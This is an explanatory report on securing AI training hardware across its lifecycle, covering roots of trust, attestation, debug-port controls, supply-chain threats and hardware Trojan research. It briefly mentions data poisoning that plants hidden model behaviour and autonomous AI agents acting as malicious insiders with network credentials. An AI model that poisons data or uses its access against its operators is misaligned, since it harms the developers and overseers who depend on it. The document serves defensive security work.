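# Security of AI Training Hardware from Design to Disposal

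## What makes up an AI training cluster, and what is there to protect?

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to adjust a model's numerical parameters until it performs well. Clusters for the largest models contain tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Hardware security for such a cluster covers whether a chip is the one its maker designed, whether the low-level software on it is the approved version, who can read the data passing through it, and what data remains on it when it leaves the building. The work starts while engineers are designing the chip and ends when somebody wipes or shreds it, and many companies handle it in between.

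Official guidance for this setting is recent. NIST, the US standards agency, has released the first public draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and concludes that AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own.

### From the chip outwards

An accelerator's compute cores share a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data to the cores much faster than ordinary server memory can. During training, the HBM holds the model's parameters, the current batch of data, and the gradients, which the training software uses to work out how to change each parameter. In mid-2025, most accelerators in use were NVIDIA designs made by the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).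 AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs.

Accelerators depend on a host processor (CPU), which runs the operating system, fetches data and assigns them work. In many servers the two communicate over PCIe, a standard internal connection. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, along with network cards and data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors.

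Server boards also carry a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets an administrator switch the server on and off, change its startup settings and install updates, even when no operating system is running. The BMC has its own "out-of-band" management network, apart from the one that carries training traffic. An operator with thousands of servers could hardly do without BMCs, which are just as useful to an intruder. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, and routes from the BMC into the host.

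Two kinds of network connect the accelerators. Inside a rack, they use very fast direct links. In the NVL72 rack from NVIDIA's previous generation, Blackwell, 72 accelerators communicate through nine switches using NVLink, the company's own link technology. NVIDIA gives the GPU-to-GPU bandwidth of the newer version as 3.6 terabytes per second. Between racks, traffic runs over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Training needs this speed because accelerators must repeatedly combine their gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. To save time, network cards read and write the memory of other machines directly, so much of the traffic bypasses the operating system, where most monitoring tools run.

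A training cluster keeps raw text, images and video in cheap object storage. Faster file systems supply data to the accelerators and store checkpoints, the saved states from which a run can resume after a fault.

Nearly all of these parts run firmware, low-level software stored on the component itself. Firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and it survives reinstalling the operating system and sometimes replacing the disks. A single NVL72 rack therefore contains well over a hundred devices that boot from their own firmware.

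For the overall picture, Guo and Tomlinson divide the data centre into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the accelerators, their hosts and the fast networks. Data preparation, training and the running of finished models all happen here.
- The data storage zone contains the layered storage, with datasets, checkpoints and finished models.
- The access zone is the border with the outside world. It authenticates users and administrators, receives requests to the models and moves datasets in and out.
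- The management zone contains the systems for configuration, scheduling, logging and monitoring. The BMCs' network leads here.

The draft leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and the supply chain as a whole to a companion effort, although it does discuss supplier threats.

Scale also changes the security problem. In the largest clusters, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and a single failed node can halt a training run of several weeks. Operators therefore replace parts constantly, and an unexpected fault is weak evidence of an attack. Some defective chips also pass the manufacturer's tests and then return wrong results without an error message, a problem called silent data corruption. From the outside, an operator may find it hard to tell such a chip from a sabotaged one.

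### The assets, and where they are readable

Most of the discussion has centred on model weights, the trained parameters that encode what a model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, attributes this focus to weights being much harder to produce than to use once stolen. Producing them takes computing power, data and algorithms, with a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen copy takes only hardware to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights.

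Weights are readable wherever a processor is computing with them, which in training means the accelerator's cores and HBM. Without further encryption, they are also readable in the host's memory, on the links between chips and in every checkpoint. The director of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that drafts security requirements for AI companies, said in a talk titled *Security* that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. The task force's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a design in which data arrives encrypted, only the accelerator decrypts it, and the accelerator encrypts it again before the host can reach it.

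The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. Frontier models take up terabytes, and transferring a single terabyte at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days. For this reason, the SL5 draft requires physical limits on outgoing bandwidth around any system with direct access to the weights.

Cryptographic keys are too small for transfer time to protect them. A typical secret key is 32 bytes long and would cross the same connection in a fraction of a millisecond. Anyone who has the key to an encrypted checkpoint can read the checkpoint once they obtain a copy. Keys for stored data belong in a key management system, and a device's own private key belongs in protected storage inside the chip. The hardware maker keeps its firmware signing key outside the cluster, so the operator depends on a key it cannot protect.

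Training data is readable in the host's memory during preparation and in the accelerator during training, and also in storage if the operator leaves it unencrypted there. Secrecy matters less for training data than for weights, since developers take much of the data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. Tampering is the larger worry, because an attacker who alters the data can plant hidden behaviour in the model.

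Algorithms are the asset that hardware protects least, because they exist in documents, on screens and in people's heads as well as in code on the cluster, and some can be explained in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, while stolen weights are a working model at once, but the method can be applied to one model generation after another.

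The last asset is the training run itself, which must finish and compute what its owners intended. RAND's 2024 analysis covered only theft. The SL5 draft adds integrity and availability. So does the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information that lists attempts to change a system's behaviour or disrupt its service alongside the theft of models. A run's integrity depends on every chip, link and firmware image used in the calculation, so guarding any one of them is not enough. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers disturbed the memory of GPUs and badly reduced the accuracy of the models on them.

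### The attackers

A remote intruder starts from the internet and must get in through the access zone or a management interface left exposed. A malicious tenant already has access as a paying customer. Where several customers share hardware, a tenant may try to break out of its virtual machine or read data the previous customer left in uncleared accelerator memory. A tenant who rents a whole physical server may even be able to plant altered firmware that stays on the machine after the rental ends.

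Insiders have access as part of their job. For hardware, the relevant insider may well be a technician or contractor with a few minutes at an open rack, rather than a researcher. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes Attack of 2021, in which researchers with physical access to a GPU extracted entire neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic. Guo and Tomlinson, like the SL5 draft, now count AI systems among possible insiders, since autonomous agents hold credentials and act inside the network.

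A compromised supplier can alter a chip, a board or a firmware image on its way to the customer, before the operator has any defences in place. Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, and blame intense demand, which has shortened development cycles.

A state can use all these routes together. It can also reuse what it has built for earlier operations, so an attack that would cost a newcomer millions may cost an intelligence agency very little extra. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A company is in a harder position if its own government might use state powers against it.

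### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND ranked these attackers' operations in five classes by the people, time and money they involve. Each class has a matching security level (SL), which a system reaches when it can withstand operations of that class.

| Level | Operations the system should withstand | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
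| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

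The figures are rough equivalents. An insider, for instance, falls under SL3 with far less money than the table shows, because their access compensates for the smaller budget. The definitions are also more cautious at higher levels. RAND wrote that an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

The higher security levels rely more on hardware. At critical points, SL4 replaces software and general-purpose hardware with output limits enforced in hardware and confidential computing, which shields data from the machine that processes it. SL5 adds a completely isolated network and mathematical verification of key hardware components. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures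 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Given this disagreement, the upper benchmarks are better read as informed proposals than as tested thresholds.

The SL5 draft of March 2026 adopts the definition of the top attacker almost unchanged. This attacker can run operations comparable to those of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, and the task force wants such companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Lower levels are also becoming standards. The agenda of a 2026 workshop at NIST on AI data centre security listed a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on the SL5 draft.

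### The basic cryptographic tools

Almost every protection for this hardware uses the same few tools.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same hash, and for a 256-bit hash, guessing would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. The hash of the firmware or settings that a device has loaded is called a measurement, and the hash of the approved version is called its reference value. Checking one against the other means comparing only 32 bytes, however large the firmware is.

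Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from the hash of a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. Makers sign their firmware so that a chip can reject code from anyone else. A valid signature does not show that the code is free of mistakes, or that the maker is still the only one with the private key.

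A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. An accelerator's maker signs a certificate stating that a key belongs to one physical chip. Anyone checking the certificate follows a chain of signatures up to the maker's root certificate, which they have to accept on other grounds.

A device's root of trust is the small part that starts all the other checks. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as an immutable component that protects keys and verifies software before it runs. The root of trust has to be correct from the beginning because nothing else checks it.

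Attestation combines these tools. The device signs a report of its identity and measurements. A separate service, the verifier, compares the report with the reference values and decides whether to accept the device.

Encryption has long protected data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute with it. Confidential computing protects data in use by isolating the working memory in hardware, so that the host's operating system and the operator's administrators cannot read it. RAND's experts strongly agreed in 2024 that this was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for production. It has since spread from single chips to whole racks. VentureBeat reported that Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its GPUs, CPUs and NVLink connections. Data is still readable inside the chips, and Thiergart and colleagues note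 that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from the threats they address.

### Seven phases, and a flaw in the first

A device passes through seven phases. In the design phase, engineers design its circuits and initial code. In manufacture, factories produce and package the chip, and the maker gives it keys and a certificate. During delivery, the device passes through server builders, distributors and carriers. At enrolment, the operator checks it, records it and gives it credentials for the cluster. Operation includes updates and monitoring. During repair, technicians open machines and swap parts. Retirement includes sanitization, which means making any data left on the device infeasible to recover.

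An error made early can undo the controls of all later phases. One example is a programming mistake in the boot ROM, the read-only memory that holds the first code a chip runs. This code is part of the root of trust and should check the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware and record a measurement of that firmware. The mistake could let someone who controls the host, or has physical access to the board, skip the check.

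The factory then builds the flaw into every copy of the chip. Because the chips are genuine, the maker issues genuine certificates for them, and inspectors find nothing wrong at delivery. At enrolment, altered firmware can report the reference value instead of its own measurement. If it can also use the chip's signing key, the verifier receives a valid report and admits the device. During operation, the maker can publish corrected firmware, but the chip still starts from the flawed code, so the attacker can get back in the same way. At retirement, the command to erase the keys may run on the attacker's firmware, so a confirmation doesn't prove that the keys were erased.

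*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that firmware in read-only memory cannot be digitally edited. Unlike a bug in an ordinary driver, a bug in this firmware therefore cannot be fixed with a software update, and the maker has to produce a corrected chip. Until it arrives, the operator can restrict physical access to the affected machines or stop using them for sensitive work.

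## Which protections have to be built into the chip?

A maker cannot correct a chip's boot ROM, its circuits or the secrets burned in at the factory after the chip has shipped. The first signature check at power-on, the device's identity, the locks on its debug ports and the barrier between its memory and the host all depend on these parts, so these protections must be correct before production starts.

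Caliptra is an open root of trust, whereas many others are proprietary and hard for outsiders to inspect. It is a block of circuitry and code, under one square millimetre in size, that a maker places inside a larger chip such as a GPU, CPU or network card. It began at the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-centre companies share hardware designs. The current specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, covers the circuits and the firmware. Makers are expected to use the reference code unmodified, but they decide how to fit the block into their own silicon, including how to protect it against physical attack at the layout level.

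### Secure and measured start-up

Caliptra's microcontroller is among the first parts of the chip to start when the power comes on. It runs code from read-only memory (ROM). Before the ROM code runs any other code, it has to use a trusted public key to verify that the maker signed that code.

The key cannot simply come with the firmware, because an attacker could supply altered firmware together with a key of their own. During manufacture, the maker therefore burns a 384-bit hash of its list of keys into fuses, memory cells that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. At start-up, the ROM works through the firmware package in order:

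1. It hashes the list of keys in the package and compares the result with the hash in the fuses.
2. It checks that the key in use is on the list and that the maker has not revoked it.
3. It verifies two signatures on the package's header, one from the maker and one from the hardware's owner.
4. It hashes the firmware itself and compares the results with the hashes that the signatures cover.
5. It compares the firmware's security version with a counter in the fuses.

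If a signature check fails, Caliptra does not run the firmware and signals to the rest of the chip that it needs a good copy. The owner's signature lets the owner limit which of the maker's releases can run on its machines. If the owner has not burned a hash of its key into the chip, the ROM accepts whatever owner key the package contains, but records that key so a verifier can see it later.

Signature checks determine whether firmware may run, but they don't record which approved version ran. Measured start-up adds that record. Each stage loads the next one, checks it, stores its measurement in Caliptra and only then hands over control. Otherwise, malicious firmware could run before being measured and supply a false measurement of itself.

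Caliptra keeps some measurements in registers that firmware can add to but cannot overwrite. To add a measurement *m*, the hardware joins it to the register's old value *R* and hashes the two together:

R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub> ‖ m)

The final value of a cumulative register depends on every measurement and on their order. This is useful because Caliptra's firmware can be updated without a restart. Suppose one device went straight from version A to C, while another passed through B, which turns out to be flawed. Both now run C, but their cumulative registers differ, and a log of the updates lets a verifier recompute each value and find the device that ran B.

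Caliptra's record is reliable only if the measurements it receives are accurate. In its simpler "passive" mode, the rest of the chip checks its own firmware and sends Caliptra the measurements. CHIPS Alliance lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat but gives no mitigation. The fuller "subsystem" mode, new in version 2, reduces this risk by having Caliptra authorise the chip's other firmware as well. Caliptra can also hold only eight measurements before its main firmware is running, and a chip that exceeds this number must disable attestation until the next full restart.

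### Blocking a return to old firmware

A signature never stops being valid by itself. If a maker fixes a serious flaw in version 5, version 4 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can write to the chip's storage could reinstall version 4 and exploit the flaw.

The counter in step 5 prevents this. Each firmware release has a security version number in its signed header. If that number is lower than the counter in the fuses, Caliptra will not start the firmware, even if the signature is valid. Because fuses only change in one direction, nobody can turn the counter back.

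Makers raise the rollback counter only for releases that close a security hole, since each increase uses up fuses. CHIPS Alliance requires room for a count of at least 64 and expects makers to use it sparingly. Until somebody raises the counter, an operator can still return to an earlier release, even after the fix is published. Large operators want this option in case an update causes faults. A maker that handles rollback elsewhere can also switch off Caliptra's check with a fuse, though this setting shows up in the chip's measurements.

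Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, makes rollback protection mandatory under OCP S.O.L.I.D., the Open Compute Project's security baseline for data-centre devices.

### From one secret to a chain of identities

A verifier needs to identify both the chip and the code it is running. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, links the two by deriving a series of secrets from a single one.

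The starting point is the unique device secret, a random value that differs from chip to chip. Caliptra keeps its 512-bit seed scrambled in fuses. At a full restart, the hardware unscrambles the seed, uses it to derive the first identity and immediately clears it, so firmware never reads it.

Every later stage gets a secret of its own, called a compound device identifier (CDI):

CDI<sub>n+1</sub> = HMAC(CDI<sub>n</sub>, H(firmware<sub>n+1</sub>) ‖ settings<sub>n+1</sub>)

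HMAC is a hash with a key, which here is the previous stage's secret. Nobody can compute the output without the key or work back from the output to the key. The settings are whatever else affects security, such as whether debugging is on. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* gives the firmware hash and the configuration data 64 bytes each. Each stage derives a key pair from its CDI, and the previous stage signs a certificate for the public key that includes the new firmware's measurement.

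Caliptra has four main layers:

| Identity | What it adds to the secret before it | Who signs its certificate | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity | Nothing; it comes from the unique device secret | The maker | Nothing |
| Local device identity | Random data that the owner burns in | The initial identity | New data from the owner |
| First-firmware identity | Hash of the first firmware, debug state, owner's key | The local identity | A change to any of these |
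| Runtime identity | Hash of the main firmware | The first-firmware identity | Any change to the main firmware |

If an attacker alters one bit of the main firmware, the HMAC produces a different secret and therefore a different key pair. The altered firmware can still sign reports, but not with the approved version's key, which it cannot compute because the previous stage makes its own secret inaccessible before handing over control. Recovering from a flaw in the main firmware is also straightforward, because the corrected version gets a new key and verifiers stop accepting the old one.

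All this fails if the flaw is in the ROM, because an attacker who obtains a secret at that level can put the *approved* firmware's hash into the formula and derive every key that an uncompromised chip would have. The boot ROM mistake described earlier could let altered firmware pass as genuine in this way.

The local identity helps protect against theft of the device secret before delivery. Its keys also depend on data the owner adds later, so someone who copied the secret in the factory cannot derive them. The owner has only 32 bytes of fuses for this data, and a second-hand buyer may find them already used.

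Physical theft of the secret is harder to rule out. The key that unscrambles the seed is part of the circuit design and identical in every chip of its kind. CHIPS Alliance expects such a shared key to lose all its protective value within a number of quarters, because an attacker can extract it by cutting open a single chip that nobody will miss. The alliance therefore wants makers to shield the fuses so that reading them ruins the chip. Caliptra's threat model otherwise excludes attacks that open the package, but it includes voltage glitches and measurements of power use.

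### Debug ports and lifecycle states

Engineers diagnose faults in a new chip through a debug port, usually of a type called JTAG, which lets them halt a processor and read its registers and memory. On a chip in a training cluster, the same port could expose keys or model weights. Makers can hardly leave the port out, so the chip has to record which stage of its life it is in and open or close the port accordingly.

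CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes these states:

| State | What happens | Debug access |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The chip is blank | Closed |
| Test | The factory looks for defects, in up to eight rounds | Open during a round, closed between rounds |
| Manufacturing | The factory adds the device secret and the hashes of the maker's keys | Partly open; a secret token opens more |
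| Production | The chip is in normal use | Closed, unless the chip accepts a signed request |
| Return for analysis | The maker investigates a returned chip | Open |
| Scrap | The chip erases its secret fuses | Closed |

The chip records its state in fuses, which can't be reset, so it can't return to an earlier state. If a production chip could go back to the test state, an attacker could read its contents using only factory test equipment.

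One-way movement between states doesn't protect returned chips, because the return state comes after production and reopens the ports. The chip therefore has to require authorisation and erase its secrets before entering that state. In OpenTitan, another open root-of-trust design, a production chip needs a token to enter the return state, and the hardware first erases all the owner's stored code and data, according to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*. OpenTitan also has a final production state from which a chip can never enter the return state. An owner who chooses it keeps the ports closed but gives up some of the maker's help with faults.

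Caliptra also allows debugging without leaving the production state, which operators use mainly during repair. Under CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification for the subsystem, somebody must first set a physical signal on the chip at restart. The hardware then clears the device secret and the owner's added data before it opens any debug port. Next, the chip issues a random challenge, and the person asking for access must return it with two valid signatures from keys whose hash is in the fuses. The chip can have up to eight access levels, each with its own keys, so a technician can read an error log without getting control of the processor.

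In the manufacturing state, a secret token replaces the signatures. CHIPS Alliance justifies this simpler check by noting that the chip is still in an authorised facility. That is reasonable for a well-run factory, but it makes the security of unfinished chips depend on how well the factory guards its tokens.

Hummel's rules for debugging are close to Caliptra's design. Debug features must be off by default, can be enabled only at a restart, and must not give access to secrets that survive a restart. The device must also include the debug state in its measurements. Caliptra mixes this state into the DICE formula, so a chip has different keys when its debug ports are open than when they are closed.

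### Which chips contain Caliptra?

Support for Caliptra is easier to document than its presence in particular products. Hummel names it as the preferred root of trust for servers and other complete platforms. ABI Research reports that cloud providers are increasingly embedding it, and Antmicro's *Caliptra* lists Marvell, ASPEED, Nuvoton, Axiado and ScaleFlux as community members. CHIPS Alliance (2025) reports that reviewers have audited its circuit design, ROM and firmware under OCP S.A.F.E., the Open Compute Project's audit scheme.

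Operators can't tell from any of this whether a given 2026 accelerator or processor ships with Caliptra. A company can contribute to the project without using it in every chip, and a chip with version 1 lacks the subsystem mode and the ML-DSA signatures of version 2. Operators need a statement from the maker for each model and version.

Several large companies have their own roots of trust. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares those in NVIDIA's Hopper accelerators and Google's TPU v5p, which relies on Google's Titan chip, with Microsoft's Cerberus system. Such designs use similar principles for secure start-up and device identity, but the details above are specific to Caliptra.

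### Who controls the accelerator's memory?

A root of trust can confirm that an accelerator started with approved firmware, but it doesn't by itself stop the host from reading the accelerator's memory afterwards. Hosts normally have this access because they load data and collect results by direct memory access, in which one device reads or writes another's memory without involving its processor.

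Current designs can block it, but they differ in which component enforces the block. According to the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification in NVIDIA's Blackwell depend on the host CPU's own confidential computing, a protected environment within the CPU. The operator then has to trust the CPU's hardware and firmware as well as the accelerator's, and a successful attack on the CPU's protected environment could also expose what is on the accelerator.

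The draft calls for an accelerator that can block the host's access to sensitive regions of memory, even when an administrator has full control of the host. For the encrypted data path described earlier, the accelerator must withdraw the host's access to the memory concerned before it decrypts incoming data, and must finish encrypting the results before it restores that access. If it decrypted first, the host could briefly read the data. The accelerator also needs its own key storage, which the host cannot reach. Encryption on the links between accelerators is a separate requirement.

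Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a research architecture from 2024, as evidence that this can work. Under Ascend-CC, the user does not have to trust the CPU, and the device controls its own memory isolation. A research design shows that the approach is feasible, but not that a maker can build it into a product at acceptable cost and speed. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for deployment. Blackwell's approach has a practical advantage because chips that use it are already on sale.

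### When approved operations add up to a leak

Even with the lock moved to the accelerator, the host still decides which tasks the accelerator runs and when. The SL5 draft requires a valid signature on all code that runs on accelerators with access to protected weights, down to the individual operations that make up a workload. Thiergart and colleagues worry that this is not enough, because a compromised host could combine authorised operations in unauthorised ways, which they call a composition attack.

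A host that can choose the order and inputs of signed operations could use them to extract model weights. For example, one operation might copy a block of memory and another might return a buffer of results to the host. Training needs both, and neither leaks anything when used as intended. But the host could copy the weights into the results buffer and then have the buffer returned, and every signature check would succeed. According to the draft, current implementations have no mechanism to prevent this.

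It names two possible remedies. The first is task sequence verification, in which the accelerator's firmware accepts operations only in an approved order. Ascend-CC includes a version in which the firmware also attests to the sequence. The second is to restrict workloads to fused kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on the accelerator, and fusing several into one removes the points at which the host could rearrange them. The organisation has to verify that the fused kernels leak nothing, alone or in combination.

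The choice depends partly on who can do the work. Sequence verification needs support in the maker's firmware. An organisation can write fused kernels without the maker's help, but this makes its software more complicated. Both also restrict what researchers can run, which matters more for experiments that change every day than for a finished model answering requests. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either remedy is practical for training, fine-tuning or research into a model's internal workings.

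### Signatures that have to last as long as the chip

The ROM can only verify signatures with the algorithms that its designers included, and the maker cannot add new ones to an existing chip. The designers therefore have to choose an algorithm that will stay secure for as long as anyone uses the chip. The maker can still replace a compromised key, because Caliptra's key list has room for four keys of the older type and the fuses can mark each one as revoked.

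Caliptra uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key and sign malicious firmware as the maker. Hummel requires makers to sign all production firmware with a post-quantum scheme, which is designed to resist such computers. Caliptra 2 supports two post-quantum schemes and pairs either one with ECDSA, so that a forger has to break both.

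LMS, the older of the two, relies only on the strength of a hash function. Its signatures are 1,620 bytes in Caliptra, compared with 96 for ECDSA. With Caliptra's settings, each LMS key can sign only 2<sup>15</sup> (32,768) times, and the maker can have 32 such keys. The signing system must also never use the same one-time part of a key twice, because a repeat could let an attacker forge a signature.

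ML-DSA has no such limit, which makes it easier to manage, but its signatures are larger, at 4,627 bytes. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Caliptra also uses ML-DSA for device identity certificates and for requests to open the debug ports.

Cryptographers could lose confidence in a lattice scheme such as ML-DSA during a chip's life. A web browser could switch schemes through a software update, but a chip whose ROM accepts only ECDSA and ML-DSA could not. If quantum attacks on lattices became good enough, quantum computers would threaten both schemes. Advances in attacking lattices would not affect LMS. Caliptra's fuse layout has sixteen slots for hashes of the maker's keys, each with its own setting for the type of post-quantum key. The factory fills in these slots, so a maker that wants LMS as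 a fallback seems to have to set it up there.

### Agreeing on the design before tapeout

Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to put security requirements in the contract during the architecture and design phases, before tapeout, when the maker sends the finished chip design to the factory. The requirements they list for accelerators include a root of trust with a built-in identity, memory isolation controlled by the device, encrypted links, verification of all code, attestation and protection against tampering. These features take years to develop, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so chipmakers would need to know the requirements already. A single AI company may not buy enough chips to influence a design, which is one argument for shared requirements.

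S.O.L.I.D. offers such a set. Version 1.0 dates from January 2026, and Hummel (2026) specifies which parts apply to which kind of product. Accelerators have to meet nearly all the chip-level rules. Besides the ones on firmware, debugging and rollback, these include:

- The root of trust must resist fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip to make it skip a check, and side-channel analysis, which infers secrets from signs such as power use.
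- Hardware must enforce limits on temperature, power and clock speed, so that an intruder with control of the software cannot physically destroy the device.
- Shared accelerators must be configurable to keep one user's data from another, and there must be an easy way to erase all user data between uses.
- Makers must permanently disable ROM patching and any other way around secure start-up in production systems.

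An approved outside laboratory has to review the design and source code, and a short report of the review has to be public. Reviewed products may still have vulnerabilities, and the customer decides case by case whether a flaw is acceptable for the intended use and whether other defences can contain it. Hummel strongly recommends involving reviewers as early as possible, but sets no date. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that also promotes a commercial review service, suggests reviewing the draft architecture before anyone writes code, then reviewing the implementation while there is still time for changes. Some decisions, such as whether the ROM supports post-quantum signatures, are inexpensive to change only at the first review.

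The requirements are deliberately less exact than a specification. Hummel asks makers to do their best to follow the spirit of the rules, and some details are unsettled. The rule that system memory must be encrypted gives only CPU technologies as examples, so it is unclear how it applies to the HBM inside an accelerator's package. Another rule forbids any firmware update after start-up has finished. This seems to conflict with the design of Caliptra, the preferred root of trust, which is meant to support updates without a restart. A buyer who cares about either point has to settle it with the maker before tapeout.

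## How can a buyer tell that delivered hardware has not been altered?

Many parties handle an accelerator between tapeout and delivery, and no single test covers everything that could go wrong. Buyers have to combine signed records, physical inspection and sample testing, and even together these could miss a well-made alteration inside the chip.

An Intel engineer remarked that no industry standard describes the phases of the chip supply chain, according to *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025). Intel's teams had each analysed threats differently, which slowed the exchange of findings between them.

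### From the chip factory to the data centre

| Step | What an attacker could do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Change the design files or the masks (the stencils for printing circuits), or make extra chips to sell privately | The maker, by comparing finished chips with its design and checking production counts |
| Packaging | Swap a chip or memory stack, or pass off a rejected chip as a good one | The packaging company or the maker, through X-rays and electrical tests |
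| Key provisioning | Copy device secrets, or issue certificates for fake chips | The maker, if it has issued more certificates than it has made chips; a verifier, if one identity turns up twice |
| Board assembly | Add or replace a component, or load altered firmware | The board's designer, or a buyer with a trusted board for comparison |
| Server integration | Swap parts or alter the firmware of the management controller (BMC) | The buyer, with a signed list of parts and reference values for the firmware |
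| Shipping | Open, alter or replace the server | The buyer, by checking seals and repeating the checks on parts and firmware |

The buyer can carry out few of the early checks, because the maker holds the design files and the factory holds the production records.

NIST's SP 800-161, a guide to supply-chain risk for US federal agencies, covers the whole supply chain. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) lists some of the threats that SP 800-161 describes: an adversary might set up a front company that poses as a legitimate supplier, intercept genuine hardware and modify it, or compromise the body that issues certificates. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on SP 800-161 for most of its supply-chain measures. The draft calls for buyers to keep an inventory of suppliers and to write security requirements into contracts that also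 bind subcontractors, with checks extending to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers.

### Malicious circuits in the chip

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It could leak keys, disable the chip or skip a permission check. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor installed during manufacture could bypass all other security mechanisms. Public evidence on Trojans so far comes mainly from research, and none of the results below involves an AI accelerator.

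Researchers at TalTech, a university in Estonia, used everyday design software to produce a chip one millimetre square with four Trojans in it. Preventing Trojans at the design stage is harder than inserting them. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

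*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reports the best detection figures. One team introduced 40 differences between four chips and their design files, ten for each chip. Together the chips contained 3.4 million cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. The other team ground and etched each chip from the back, photographed it with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the design.

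This team found all 30 differences on the three chips made with older 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre processes. On the 28-nanometre chip, it found seven of ten and missed three, all of them cells that the first team had replaced with others. The software also raised 360 false alarms on that chip. Someone has to check each alarm, even though many come from dust or debris.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images. Its improved software found every planted difference, so better analysis could have caught the three that Puschner and colleagues missed. But the paper also identified seven pairs of cells with different functions that its method could not tell apart, five in the 28-nanometre process and one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre processes. Many of these pairs contain cells that do opposite things, such as one that passes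 a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the permission-checking circuit approve every request, so any program could read protected memory. They tested the design in simulation but never manufactured it. The backdoor was simple and would be exposed as soon as an ordinary program tried to use a forbidden resource and succeeded. A Trojan that activates only on a trigger would need many more changed cells.

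More expensive imaging might distinguish some of these pairs. It would be cheaper for designers to avoid the ambiguous cells, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have very little effect on chip area or speed. An operator can ask the maker to do this, but only before tapeout.

Microscope inspection is poorly suited to accelerators. It destroys the chip and requires the design file, which a buyer would not normally have. It is also slow. Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a large accelerator chip, which measures around 800 square millimetres and has much finer features.

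An inspector who doesn't have the design file can compare a chip with a "golden chip", one known to be unaltered. But if all the available chips come from the same factory, it is hard to be sure that any of them is unaltered.

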